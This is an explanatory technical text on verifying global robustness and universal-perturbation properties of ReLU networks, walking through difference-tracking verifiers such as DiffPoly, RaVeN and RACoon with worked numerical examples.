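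*NeuroDiff* also improves the opposite bound. When the second run is active, −ẑ is at most −â, so the upper line can start at (l, −â) instead of (l, 0). For example, if ẑ is in [0.05, 0.3] and Δz is in [−0.1, 0.1], the two general lines allow Δh to range from −0.05 to 0.05 at Δz = 0. The improved upper line is 0.75Δz + 0.025. With Δz as the lower bound, the range at Δz = 0 shrinks to [0, 0.025].

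### Choosing between the two kinds of bound

According to Fukuda and colleagues, DiffPoly has rules based on the states of the two ReLUs and rules based on the sign of Δz. The state-based rules are clearly better when both ReLUs are inactive, because the true difference is 0 but the general lines may still allow values from l to u. They are also better when both are active, because the general lines allow for one ReLU switching off while the other stays on, which the verifier has already ruled out.

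When both ReLUs are unstable, the better choice depends on how the range of Δz compares with the ranges of z and ẑ. In global robustness, the input region is usually large and the permitted distance small. Suppose z and ẑ each range over [−2, 2] and Δz over [−0.1, 0.1]. With α = α̂ = 0, the state-based bounds allow Δh to reach 2 in either direction. Setting both slopes to 0.5 reduces this to 1.05, and no other choice of slopes does better. The general lines keep Δh between −0.1 and 0.1.

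Now suppose both ReLUs are barely unstable, with z and ẑ in [−2, 0.01], while Δz ranges over [−1, 1]. The general lines allow an output difference of up to 1. But both outputs lie between 0 and 0.01, so they can differ by at most 0.01. The state-based bounds with α = α̂ = 0 give exactly this limit.

All these bounds are sound, so the verifier can keep both kinds and use the tighter one. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen and colleagues do this with plain numbers. For two unstable ReLUs and a Δz of unknown sign, they take the larger of l and −b̂ as the lower bound on Δh. They add in a footnote that the smaller of u and b is a valid upper bound, which they had not yet proved when they submitted the paper. A linear program can include all the lines as constraints. But back-substitution needs a single expression for each bound, so the verifier has to choose one line or try several and keep the best result.

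Keeping the bounds on Δz can help even when the state-based formula is exact. Suppose a global robustness verifier has split a problem into cases, and in one of them z lies in [0, 3], ẑ lies in [−3, 0], and Δz is still in [−0.1, 0.1]. The table gives Δh = z, which is exact. But if the verifier then uses only the range of z, it can conclude only that Δh is at most 3. The bound Δh ≤ Δz lowers this limit to 0.1, because two values on opposite sides of zero and at most 0.1 apart must both lie within 0.1 of zero.

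## How does DiffPoly carry difference bounds from input to output?

A bound on Δh at one ReLU helps only if the verifier can carry it through the remaining layers. As Fukuda and colleagues describe it, DiffPoly does this with linear expressions as well as numbers, because using numbers alone would lose much of the precision.

### What the verifier stores

For each neuron, DiffPoly keeps DeepPoly's linear bounds and numeric range in each run, and adds linear bounds and a numeric range for the difference in the neuron's value between runs.

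| Quantity | Variables in its linear bounds | Numeric range |
|---|---|---|
| z | h in the previous layer | [a, b] |
| ẑ | ĥ in the previous layer | [â, b̂] |
| Δz | Δh in the previous layer | [l, u] |
| h | z | [max(0, a), max(0, b)] |
| ĥ | ẑ | [max(0, â), max(0, b̂)] |
| Δh | z, ẑ and Δz | [min(0, l), max(0, u)] or tighter |

Δz needs its own entry because the ranges of z and ẑ do not show how close the two values are.

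For global robustness, one ordinary DeepPoly analysis covers both runs, and the verifier only has to add the entries for the differences. Universal perturbations require a separate DeepPoly analysis for each run.

### Weighted sums lose no precision

Because the equation Δz = WΔh is exact, the verifier can use WΔh as both the lower and the upper linear bound on Δz. Convolutions and average pooling are also weighted sums, so the same rule applies to them.

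Comparing two different networks is harder. Paulsen and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for a network with weights W and a modified copy with weights Ŵ. Leaving out the constants, it is

Wh − Ŵĥ = ŴΔh + (W − Ŵ)h

The last term depends on the size of h itself, so the two networks' outputs can differ even when their inputs are identical. For two runs of one network, W = Ŵ and the term disappears.

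### The procedure

1. **Set up the inputs.** For global robustness, x and x̂ range over the region X, and each coordinate of Δx lies in [−ε, ε]. For two images p and p̂ with a shared perturbation v, the inputs are x = p + v and x̂ = p̂ + v, so Δx is the fixed vector p − p̂.
2. **Write down the weighted sums** z = Wh + b, ẑ = Wĥ + b and Δz = WΔh for the next layer.
3. **Back-substitute** each of these expressions until only inputs remain, and find its smallest and largest values over all permitted pairs of inputs. These values are the ranges [a, b], [â, b̂] and [l, u].
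4. **Choose a rule for each ReLU** on the basis of these ranges, and store the resulting linear bounds on h, ĥ and Δh.
5. **Repeat steps 2 to 4** up to the output layer, which has no ReLU. If the range of the output difference lies within [−δ, δ], the network is globally robust for that δ.

In the coefficients that Fukuda and colleagues tabulate for step 4, the sign of Δz matters only when both ReLUs are unstable.

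For universal perturbations, the last step bounds a combination of the two margins, such as their sum, instead of an output difference.

The lines in step 4 depend on l and u, so the verifier can't postpone step 3 until the end and must back-substitute from every layer. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies this as a main reason why DeepPoly takes more computation than backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients during training. Backpropagation usually starts only at the last layer, which typically has orders of magnitude fewer neurons than the intermediate convolutional layers.

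### Expressions that mix the runs

Fukuda and colleagues describe only the forward pass, but DeepPoly's back-substitution extends directly to difference neurons. The expression Δz = WΔh initially contains only differences. Values from single runs enter when the verifier applies a state-based rule. Suppose Δz₃ = Δh₁ + Δh₂. At neuron 1 both ReLUs are unstable and Δz₁ lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. At neuron 2 only the first run's ReLU is active, so Δh₂ = z₂. The upper bound becomes

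Δz₃ ≤ 0.5Δz₁ + 0.05 + z₂

In general, the verifier handles expressions of the form

A·h + Â·ĥ + D·Δh + c

where A, Â and D are lists of coefficients, c is a constant, and the dot means that each coefficient multiplies its own neuron. DeepPoly's rule of choosing each replacement by the sign of the coefficient, which *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) writes out formally, works for h, ĥ and Δh alike. After each replacement the verifier inserts the weighted sums for z, ẑ and Δz and adds up the coefficients of each variable, so that terms arriving by different paths can cancel.

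### Evaluating over linked inputs

At the end of back-substitution, the expression contains only x, x̂ and Δx. Since Δx = x − x̂, we can eliminate Δx and maximize over the pairs (x, x̂) that the input relation permits. Bounding the three separately would also be sound, but the bound could be looser.

In the one-input example, x and x̂ lie in [0, 1] and are at most 0.1 apart. The permitted pairs form a narrow strip with six corners: (0, 0), (0.1, 0), (1, 0.9), (1, 1), (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.1). A linear expression reaches its maximum over the strip at a corner, so the verifier needs to check only these six points. With more inputs, global robustness limits each coordinate separately, so the verifier can check six corners per coordinate and add the maxima.

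This evaluation already helps without any difference neurons. DeepPoly's bounds on the example network's output are −x − 0.5 ≤ o ≤ −0.5x − 0.5, and the same bounds hold for ô with x̂ in place of x. Subtracting the lower bound on ô from the upper bound on o gives

o − ô ≤ −0.5x + x̂

If x and x̂ could vary independently, the right side could reach 1. Over the strip, its maximum is 0.55, at x = 0.9 and x̂ = 1. Linking only the inputs therefore narrows the bound from ±1 to ±0.55, which is still much wider than the true ±0.1.

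For a shared perturbation there is a simple formula. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the single-run version: if no coordinate of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, the maximum of A·x + c is A·x₀ + c + ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. With two runs, inserting x = p + v and x̂ = p̂ + v gives the maximum

A·p + Â·p̂ + D·(p − p̂) + c + ε‖A + Â‖₁

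The verifier adds the coefficients of the two runs before it takes absolute values. If a pixel has coefficient 3 in A and −3 in Â, the coefficients cancel, so changing that pixel has no effect on the bound. Evaluating the runs separately would add 6ε to the bound for that pixel.

### The running example

The example network computes z₁ = x − 0.5, z₂ = x + 0.5 and o = h₁ − h₂. Subtracting one execution from the other cancels both constants, so Δz₁ = Δz₂ = Δx, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

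At the first neuron, z₁ and ẑ₁ range over [−0.5, 0.5], and both ReLUs are unstable. The two lines for Δh with l = −0.1 and u = 0.1 give

0.5Δx − 0.05 ≤ Δh₁ ≤ 0.5Δx + 0.05

At the second neuron both ReLUs are active, so Δh₂ = Δx exactly. The output difference is Δo = Δh₁ − Δh₂, and back-substitution yields

−0.5Δx − 0.05 ≤ Δo ≤ −0.5Δx + 0.05

The upper bound has a maximum of 0.1 at Δx = −0.1, and the lower bound has a minimum of −0.1 at Δx = 0.1. DiffPoly therefore finds the range [−0.1, 0.1], which is exact.

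The linear bounds are still loose by 0.05 at Δx = 0 because of the ReLU relaxation. The range is exact only because the output difference reaches its extremes at the ends of the interval, where this slack does not widen the range.

### Why the cancellation needs symbolic bounds

If the verifier stored only the numeric ranges of the differences, it would subtract the range [−0.1, 0.1] for Δh₂ from the same range for Δh₁ and get [−0.2, 0.2] for Δo. Δo could reach 0.2 only if Δh₁ were 0.1 and Δh₂ were −0.1, but the first requires Δx to be 0.1 and the second requires it to be −0.1. The linear bounds rule out this combination because both contain the same Δx, and half of it cancels when the verifier subtracts them.

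The larger gain here still comes from tracking differences at all. This reduces DeepPoly's ±1 to ±0.2 with plain ranges, and the linear expressions then halve the result. The verifier can also choose between ranges and linear bounds during back-substitution. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) notes that replacing neurons with numeric ranges is faster but less precise than replacing them with linear bounds.

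The example network that Wang and colleagues use shows the effect across two ReLU layers. With inputs in [−1, 1] that differ by at most 0.1 between the runs, the network computes

z₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂,  z₂ = −0.5x₁ + x₂,  z₃ = h₁ − h₂

and outputs ReLU(z₃). Both Δz₁ and Δz₂ lie in [−0.15, 0.15], so Δh₁ ≤ 0.5Δz₁ + 0.075 and Δh₂ ≥ 0.5Δz₂ − 0.075. Subtracting ranges would put Δz₃ in [−0.3, 0.3]. Back-substitution gives

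Δz₃ ≤ 0.5(Δz₁ − Δz₂) + 0.15 = 0.75Δx₁ − 0.25Δx₂ + 0.15 ≤ 0.25

because half of the Δx₂ term cancels. By symmetry, Δz₃ lies in [−0.25, 0.25].

This range determines the lines for the last ReLU. Wang and colleagues use ±0.3, and their linear program bounds the output difference by ±0.275. With ±0.25 instead, the upper line is 0.5Δz₃ + 0.125, and the output bound falls to ±0.25. The true bound is ±0.2. A tighter range at a hidden layer therefore helps in two ways, by limiting Δz₃ and by bringing the two lines closer together.

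*NeuroDiff*, the tool for comparing two networks, instead carries its linear expressions forward, rewriting the bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs before moving on. After a relaxation, the lower and upper expressions for a neuron differ. If a later neuron receives that value along two paths with opposite signs, the verifier has to use the upper expression on one and the lower expression on the other, so the gap between the two expressions remains.

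To avoid this, Paulsen and Wang introduce a new variable for the output difference of selected unstable neurons, which can then cancel like an input. In their example with rounded weights, the sloping lines give an output difference in [−1.97, 1.42], and adding one new variable narrows it to [−1.65, 1.18]. They limit the number of such variables because each one enlarges the matrices the tool must multiply, and they favor the earliest layers, where errors can grow the most. Back-substitution gets this cancellation at every neuron because it collects all of a neuron's coefficients before replacing it, but it needs a separate backward pass for each bound.

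### Why the bounds are sound

The proof is by induction over the layers. It shows that when the network runs on any pair of inputs that satisfies the input relation, the resulting values and the differences between them satisfy every bound the verifier has stored.

The claim holds at the input layer because the verifier copied that layer's bounds from the property. Suppose it holds for all layers before layer i. The expressions for z, ẑ and Δz in layer i are exact equations, so only their numeric ranges need proof.

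For an upper bound, the verifier replaces each variable that has a positive coefficient with its stored upper bound, and each variable that has a negative coefficient with its stored lower bound. By assumption, the stored bounds hold for this pair of inputs, so no replacement can lower the value of the expression. The verifier then takes the maximum over all permitted pairs, including this one, so the result is at least as large as the true value. The same reasoning with the signs reversed covers lower bounds.

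When the ranges are correct, the verifier never classifies an unstable ReLU as stable, and its linear bounds enclose h, ĥ and Δh. The claim therefore holds for layer i and, by the same argument at each later layer, for the output.

The proof works for any mixture of valid ReLU rules, so the verifier can choose among them heuristically. A poor choice widens the final range but can't make it wrong. However, the lines through the ends of [l, u] may fail to enclose Δh outside that interval, so if rounding makes u slightly too small at one neuron, every later bound may be unsound. An implementation therefore has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

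### From two runs to many

Global robustness involves two runs, but k-UAP accuracy and Hamming distance can involve dozens. The simplest extension is to analyze every pair of runs, and k runs have k(k − 1)/2 pairs. For each neuron, a verifier would need bounds on 190 differences for 20 runs and 1,225 for 50, in addition to bounds on the neuron's value in each run.

Many of these pairs are unnecessary. Banerjee and Singh first run a single-run verifier on each image and set aside those that the network is proven to classify correctly under every permitted perturbation. They prove that this loses no precision for k-UAP accuracy or Hamming distance, because the results for these images don't depend on the other runs.

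The saving depends on the network. For one MNIST network trained to be robust, the single-run verifier settled an average of 80.5% of 20 images, leaving about four images and six pairs. For a network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, it settled only 17% of ten images, leaving about eight images and 28 of the 45 pairs.

If too many runs remain, the verifier can focus on those closest to being proved. Banerjee and Singh rank the remaining runs by their lower bounds on the margin and consider at most about ten of them together. They use the ranking for a different kind of joint bound, but it would work equally well for choosing pairs. A limit of ten runs would leave at most 45 pairs, however many images the property includes.

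Another way to save work is to compare every run with one reference run, which takes only 19 differences for 20 runs. The other differences follow by subtraction, as in z₃ − z₂ = (z₃ − z₁) − (z₂ − z₁), where the subscripts now number the runs, but subtracting bounds can give loose bounds. Suppose a shared perturbation leaves z₂ − z₁ = 0.5 and z₃ − z₁ = 0.6 at some neuron. After the ReLU, h₂ − h₁ lies in [0, 0.5] and h₃ − h₁ in [0, 0.6], so subtracting these ranges puts h₃ − h₂ in [−0.5, 0.6]. Comparing runs 2 and 3 directly gives z₃ − z₂ = 0.1, which puts h₃ − h₂ in [0, 0.1].

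### What pairs cannot express

Even bounds on every pair of runs can miss constraints that involve three runs. Suppose three runs have the inputs t − 0.1, t and t + 0.1 at the same ReLU, with t unknown. Because the ReLU is convex, the middle output cannot exceed the average of the outer two. The pairwise bounds require only that neighboring outputs rise by between 0 and 0.1 and that the outer two differ by at most 0.2. Outputs of 0, 0.1 and 0.1 satisfy these bounds, but no value of t produces them, because the middle output is greater than 0.05, the average of the outer two.

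The same problem can arise at the outputs. Suppose the margins of three images under a shared perturbation v = (v₁, v₂), with both coordinates in [−1, 1], are

m₁ = v₁ + 0.1,  m₂ = v₂ + 0.1,  m₃ = −v₁ − v₂ + 0.1

For each pair of images, some perturbation v makes both margins negative. For example, (−0.5, −0.5) makes the network misclassify images 1 and 2, and (−0.2, 0.5) makes it misclassify images 1 and 3. But the three margins always add up to 0.3, so they can't all be negative, and the network classifies at least one of the three images correctly under any perturbation.

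The verifier cannot infer this from the ranges of the margins and their pairwise differences alone. Those ranges allow all three margins to equal −0.1, since every difference would then be zero. To exclude that case, the verifier has to keep the three expressions in v and consider them together.

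## What does a linear program over all runs add?

Back-substitution computes one bound at a time, and each difference bound involves only two runs. A linear program can hold all the runs at once. For the three images at the end of the previous section, the verifier can minimize t subject to

v₁ + 0.1 ≤ t,  v₂ + 0.1 ≤ t,  −v₁ − v₂ + 0.1 ≤ t

with v₁ and v₂ in [−1, 1]. Adding the three inequalities gives 0.3 ≤ 3t, so t is at least 0.1. Some margin is therefore always at least 0.1, and no shared perturbation fools the network on all three images.

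### The constraints

In a full verifier, the program also contains the hidden layers. For global robustness, the verifier solves the program twice, once to maximize and once to minimize the output difference Δo. T(z) is again the upper line of the single-run relaxation, and [l, u] is the range of Δz.

| Part of the program | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Inputs | x and x̂ lie in the region X |
| Input relation | −ε ≤ Δx ≤ ε in every coordinate |
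| Weighted sums in each run | z = Wh + b and ẑ = Wĥ + b |
| Weighted sums for differences | Δz = WΔh |
| Unstable ReLUs in each run | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ T(z), and the same for ĥ |
| Stable ReLUs in each run | h = 0 if inactive, h = z if active, and the same for ĥ |
| ReLU differences | l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l) |
| Definitions | Δx = x − x̂, Δz = z − ẑ, Δh = h − ĥ |

If Δz has a known sign, the simpler bounds 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δz or Δz ≤ Δh ≤ 0 replace the two sloping lines. For universal perturbations, the inputs are xᵢ + v with one shared v, and the program has a copy of the network for each image.

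Fukuda and colleagues use a program of this kind in SABRE, with a single lower line αz for each unstable ReLU. RaVeN keeps both lower edges of the triangle and adds the numeric ranges of all neurons and differences as constraints.

Some of the rows are redundant. The row Δz = WΔh adds no information once Δz and Δh are defined, because it follows from subtracting the weighted sums of the two runs. The state-based bounds on Δh, such as Δh ≤ T(z) − α̂ẑ for two unstable ReLUs, also follow from subtracting the single-run constraints. The program contains both state-based and difference-based lines, so the verifier no longer has to choose between them. The new information about hidden neurons comes from the difference-based lines and from the ranges [l, u], which the verifier must compute before writing the program.

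### Why the program is at least as tight

Each replacement in back-substitution adds a non-negative multiple of an inequality that the program's constraints imply. For example, if h has coefficient 3 in an upper bound, replacing h by T(z) adds three times the constraint h ≤ T(z). The constraints also imply the lower bound h ≥ αz, which is a weighted average of h ≥ z and h ≥ 0. The final inequality therefore holds at every point the program allows, so the program's maximum cannot exceed the back-substituted bound.

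The linear program can be strictly better because it keeps all the valid lines, while DiffPoly keeps only one lower and one upper line per difference. Banerjee and colleagues choose these lines greedily, by replacing each variable with its numeric range and keeping the line that gives the tighter bound at that neuron. In their two-image example, the upper line Δh₁ ≤ Δz₁ gives a bound of 6 and the state-based alternative gives 20.625, so DiffPoly keeps the first.

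The best line at one neuron can be a poor choice for the output. Suppose x and x̂ lie in [−1, 0.2], at most 0.4 apart, and the network computes

o = ReLU(x) − 0.5x

The ReLU's output never exceeds 0.2, so the state-based line Δh ≤ (x + 1)/6 gives an upper bound of 0.2 on Δh. The difference-based line Δh ≤ 0.5Δx + 0.2 gives 0.4. The greedy rule therefore selects the state-based line, and back-substitution over the linked inputs yields

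Δo ≤ (x + 1)/6 − 0.5Δx ≤ 0.33

The rejected line would have given Δo ≤ 0.2, because its 0.5Δx term cancels. A linear program includes both lines as constraints and finds the true maximum, 0.2.

This guarantee assumes that both methods use the same ranges for the hidden neurons. A program built from loose ranges has loose relaxations, so back-substitution with tighter ranges can give better bounds. RaVeN takes the single-run ranges from DeepZ or DeepPoly and the difference ranges from DiffPoly, then solves one large program. This final program cannot tighten a relaxation that is loose because of the range used to build it.

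### The running example

In the one-input network, the inputs are at most 0.1 apart, o = h₁ − h₂ and h₂ = x + 0.5. The triangle for h₁ is

h₁ ≥ 0,  h₁ ≥ x − 0.5,  h₁ ≤ 0.5x

First leave out the constraints on ReLU differences and link only the inputs. To maximize Δo, the solver makes h₁ as large as possible and ĥ₁ as small as possible. This gives

Δo = 0.5x − max(0, x̂ − 0.5) − (x − x̂) = −0.5x + min(x̂, 0.5)

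The maximum over the permitted pairs is 0.3, at x = 0.4 and x̂ = 0.5. By symmetry, the program puts Δo in [−0.3, 0.3].

| At x = 0.4 and x̂ = 0.5 | h₁ | ĥ₁ | o | ô | Δo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Program with only the inputs linked | 0.2 | 0 | −0.7 | −1 | 0.3 |

The solver has raised h₁ to 0.2, although the real ReLU is off. Both values are possible under their own triangles, but together they are not possible for one ReLU, because the first run's input is lower than the second's and its output is higher. The constraints on ReLU differences rule this out. Here Δz₁ = −0.1, so the upper line gives

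Δh₁ ≤ 0.5Δz₁ + 0.05 = 0

Now h₁ can't exceed ĥ₁, and Δo is at most 0.1 at this pair of inputs. The same constraint gives Δo ≤ −0.5Δx + 0.05 ≤ 0.1 everywhere, so the program gives the exact range, [−0.1, 0.1].

DiffPoly had already found this range without a linear program. Here the linear program improves on back-substitution only when the difference constraints are missing, and it then narrows the range from ±0.55 to ±0.3. Back-substitution used the lower line ĥ₁ ≥ 0. A lower line of slope 0.5 would also have given 0.3, but the verifier would have had to choose that slope in advance, while the solver in effect finds it.

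For other small distances ε, the bound is 0.25 + ε/2 with only the inputs linked and ε with the difference constraints.

### Counting errors

Verifying global robustness needs no integer variables, since the verifier only has to find the largest and smallest output difference. k-UAP accuracy and Hamming distance count misclassified images, and an image is misclassified if any wrong label scores higher than the correct one. A linear program can't express this "any" condition or count the images that meet it, so verifiers add binary variables at the output.

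Let mᵢⱼ be the correct label's output minus the output for wrong label j in run i. A compact version of the encoding is

minimize q₁ + … + qₖ  subject to

mᵢⱼ ≤ τ(1 − sᵢⱼ) for every run i and wrong label j

Σⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 1 − qᵢ for every run i

where all qᵢ and sᵢⱼ are 0 or 1, and τ is a constant larger than any possible margin. Setting qᵢ = 0 counts run i as an error. The solver can do so only by choosing some wrong label j with sᵢⱼ = 1, and this choice forces mᵢⱼ ≤ 0. If it sets qᵢ = 1, the run counts as correct and its margins are unrestricted. The minimum of the sum is a lower bound on the number of images the network still classifies correctly, which bounds both the k-UAP accuracy and the Hamming distance.

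The hidden ReLUs remain relaxed, so the number of binary variables does not depend on the size of the network. The encoding above has k times as many binary variables as the network has outputs. RaVeN uses one more per run, which makes 220 for 20 images and ten labels. With 1,000 unstable ReLUs in each of the 20 runs, an exact encoding would need 20,000 binary variables for the hidden layers alone. The solver may still have to search many combinations of values for the 220 variables, and in RaVeN this final step takes most of the running time on the larger networks.

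### Linking only the inputs

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, by Zeng and colleagues, introduced this kind of output encoding for universal perturbations. Their program leaves out the hidden layers altogether. A single-run verifier first computes a linear lower bound on each margin in terms of the perturbation:

mᵢⱼ(v) ≥ Aᵢⱼ · v + cᵢⱼ

The verifier treats the image as a constant and v as the input, so every bound is an expression in v. The program contains only the coordinates of v, a few quantities for each output, and the binary variables. In the original version, the sᵢⱼ select exactly one wrong label per image, the one with the lowest bound, and the program then checks whether that bound is positive.

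For the three images at the start of this section, separate analysis certifies none, while the joint program certifies a 3-UAP accuracy of 33%. The 33% figure is exact because the margins in the example are already linear.

Banerjee and Singh study the case where each run has a single margin and the question is whether one v makes all the margins negative. The verifier then needs no binary variables and can minimize t as at the start of this section. They prove that this minimization loses no precision for a fixed set of linear bounds. If the linear program fails to prove the property, no proof is possible from those bounds, so a better result requires different bounds.

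Banerjee and colleagues give an example with two images, (14, 11) and (11, 14), in which relaxation errors weaken these bounds and the hidden-layer constraints reduce the errors.

With only the inputs linked, the program's lower bound on the larger margin is −5.306, reached at v ≈ (−0.16, 6). At this point, z₁ in the first run is about −3.16, so the true h₁ is 0. But DeepZ, the single-run analysis, bounds this ReLU from below with a line of slope 0.625, so the margin bound uses h₁ ≈ −1.98. A ReLU output cannot be negative, but the program cannot rule out this value because the verifier has already condensed the run into a bound on v, without keeping the constraint h₁ ≥ 0.

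Writing out every layer restores this constraint and raises the minimum to −1.564. The worst case moves to v ≈ (−6, −1.84), where the solver chooses the following values:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Input to neuron 1 | −1.16 | −7.16 |
| Output of neuron 1, real | 0 | 0 |
| Output of neuron 1, in the program | 0 | 2.94 |
| Input to neuron 2 | −6.84 | 2.16 |
| Output of neuron 2, real | 0 | 2.16 |
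| Output of neuron 2, in the program | 0.78 | 2.16 |
| Margin, real | 0 | 4.32 |
| Margin, in the program | −1.564 | −1.564 |

Each run satisfies its own triangle constraints, but neuron 1's input is 6 higher in the first run than in the second, while its output is 2.94 lower. The difference constraint Δh₁ ≥ 0 rules this out. Adding the difference constraints at both neurons raises the minimum to 0, which proves the property.

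Putting all runs in one program does not capture every relation among them. RaVeN's difference constraints each involve only two runs, so they still allow the impossible outputs in the earlier example of three runs at one ReLU. Banerjee and colleagues point out that DiffPoly could track any linear combination of neurons from several runs, which would allow a constraint on all three runs together. They track only differences because the properties they study bound the differences between inputs.

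### Windows of layers

RaVeN solves its program once, after DiffPoly has computed all the ranges. The interleaving method of Wang and colleagues instead uses linear programs to compute the ranges, one neuron at a time.

For each neuron, the method takes a window of the last few layers leading to it. It writes two linked copies of this window as a linear program and finds the smallest and largest values of z and Δz. These ranges determine the relaxation of the neuron's ReLU, and a second program then bounds h and Δh. Later windows use these bounds as their input ranges. Wang and colleagues' experiments used two-layer windows for small networks that predict fuel consumption and three-layer windows for digit classifiers.

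A window that starts in the middle of the network doesn't contain the original inputs, so it can't use the input relation directly. Instead, the ranges of Δh at its first layer relate the runs. Without them, each copy of the window could start anywhere in the range of h, and the connection between the runs would be lost at the first window boundary.

The encoding uses fewer constraints than RaVeN's because only one run gets a triangle at each unstable ReLU, and the program obtains the other run's output by adding Δh. This discards the information in the second triangle.

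The method recovers precision by treating some ReLUs exactly, using binary variables instead of relaxations. It chooses the neurons with the largest relaxation gaps, and the user sets how many. Wang and colleagues treated half the neurons exactly in the fuel networks and 30 per layer in the digit classifiers. The number of programs grows linearly with the number of neurons, but the time to solve each one can grow exponentially with the number of neurons it treats exactly. Small windows keep both the programs and the number of binary variables manageable.

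Wang and colleagues' published example is the two-input network from the earlier sections, which outputs ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and has a true output difference between −0.2 and 0.2. The table gives the ranges they report for two approximations, with and without links at the hidden neurons.

| Approximation | Runs linked only at inputs and outputs | Runs linked at every neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ReLUs, one layer at a time | ±1.5 | ±0.3 |
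| Relaxed ReLUs, whole network | [−2.85, 1.5] | ±0.275 |

The first row shows the precision lost at window boundaries. The only constraints on the last window's inputs are that h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1.5] in both runs, so even an exact treatment of its ReLU gives ±1.5. Adding the constraint that Δh₁ and Δh₂ lie within ±0.15 shrinks the range to ±0.3.

The interval [−2.85, 1.5] cannot be the best result of the relaxation. Swapping the two runs leaves the problem unchanged, so the optimal range must be symmetric around zero. Solving the program with the published ranges, linked inputs and both triangles at each ReLU gives ±1.34. Linking the hidden neurons as well still narrows the range almost fivefold, to ±0.275.

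With a two-layer window, the interleaved bound would fall to ±0.25, the value obtained earlier with ranges from back-substitution.

Banerjee and colleagues describe RaVeN as more precise than the interleaving method because it uses more constraints on each ReLU difference. This is true of a single relaxation built from the same ranges. Over a whole network, however, the interleaving method could get better ranges from its per-neuron programs and exact ReLUs. They did not include the interleaving method in their experiments.

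## Can the bounds be tuned jointly for all runs?

An attacker may be able to fool a network on each of two images even though no single perturbation works on both. Consider a perturbation with one coordinate, v in [−1, 1], and suppose a verifier has these lower bounds on the two margins:

m₁(v) ≥ 0.5 + v,  m₂(v) ≥ 0.5 − v

Each bound falls to −0.5 at one end of the interval, so the verifier cannot certify either image alone. However, the two bounds add up to 1 at every v, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more, and no shared perturbation can make both margins negative.

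The proof works because the two bounds slope in opposite directions. The verifier has some influence over this because the slope α it picks for each unstable ReLU's lower line affects the linear bound on the margin. Banerjee and Singh's 2024 verifier, RACoon, chooses these slopes for several runs at once, so that the bound for one run is high where the bound for another is low. It does not compute Δz or Δh at any neuron.

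### Slopes that suit one run can fail for two

Some single-run verifiers already tune their slopes. α-CROWN, for example, adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound on one run's margin as far as it can. The result can be a poor choice when a second run matters too. Let v lie in [−1, 1] again, and suppose the margins of two runs are

m₁(v) = ReLU(v) + 0.5v − 0.5,  m₂(v) = 0.3 − 0.5v

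The first margin is negative when v is below 1/3 and the second when v is above 0.6, so the attacker can fool the network on either image but not on both at once. The larger of the two margins is smallest at v = 0.4, where both are 0.1.

Only the ReLU needs a relaxation, and its lower line gives m₁(v) ≥ (α + 0.5)v − 0.5. This bound is lowest at v = −1, where it equals −1 − α, so α = 0 is the best choice when the runs are tuned separately. The second run has no slope to tune.

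| α | Bound on m₁ | Its lowest value | Lowest value of the larger of the two bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5v − 0.5 | −1 | −0.1, at v = 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.5v − 0.5 | −2 | 0.1, at v = 0.4 |

With α = 0, both bounds are negative at v = 0.8, so no method that takes these bounds as given can prove the property. Setting α = 1 raises the first bound for positive v, where the second margin can become negative. It also lowers the first bound at v = −1, but this does no harm because the second margin is 0.8 there.

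### From a linear program to a formula

In general, back-substitution gives each run i a bound

mᵢ(v) ≥ Aᵢ · v + cᵢ

in which Aᵢ and cᵢ depend on αᵢ, the list of all slopes in that run. For fixed slopes, the verifier can solve the small linear program from the previous section:

minimize t  subject to  Aᵢ · v + cᵢ ≤ t for every run i, and ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

A minimum of zero or more proves that no shared perturbation fools the network on all the runs. When the slopes can vary, the problem is no longer linear, because back-substitution multiplies slopes from different layers. The verifier also has to choose the slopes to maximize a quantity that is itself a minimum over v.

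Banerjee and Singh get around this with the dual of the linear program. They give each constraint a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and add the weighted constraints to the objective:

t + Σᵢ λᵢ(Aᵢ · v + cᵢ − t) = (1 − Σᵢ λᵢ)t + Σᵢ λᵢ(Aᵢ · v + cᵢ)

Since t can be any number, the minimum of this expression is −∞ unless the weights sum to 1. If they do, t drops out and a weighted average of the bounds remains. Linear programming duality guarantees that the best choice of weights recovers the original minimum exactly:

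max over λ of  min over v of  Σᵢ λᵢ(Aᵢ · v + cᵢ)

The inner minimum follows from the earlier formula for a shared perturbation, now with weights. Coordinate d of v has the combined coefficient Σᵢ λᵢAᵢ[d], and the minimum is

G(α, λ) = Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ − ε Σ_d |Σᵢ λᵢAᵢ[d]|

As before, coefficients from different runs can cancel. In the first example, G = 0.5 − |λ₁ − λ₂|. Verifying one run alone puts all the weight on that run, which gives G = −0.5. Equal weights give G = 0.5, which is the true minimum of the larger bound.

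The formula works for any number of runs. For the three images at the start of the previous section, weights of 1/3 cancel both coordinates of v and give G = 0.1, the same value as the linear program. Banerjee and Singh also extend the formula to perturbations bounded in other norms. For example, if the Euclidean length of v is bounded, the Euclidean length of the combined coefficient vector replaces the sum of absolute values.

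### Gradient ascent and early stopping

G is an explicit function of the slopes and weights, so the verifier can calculate its gradient and improve all of them together. After each step, RACoon moves any slope that has left its permitted range back to the nearest end, which makes the method a projected gradient ascent. For the weights, it uses unrestricted numbers sᵢ and sets

λᵢ = σ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(sⱼ)

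where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights are then always positive and always sum to 1. The published experiments use 20 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient ascent.

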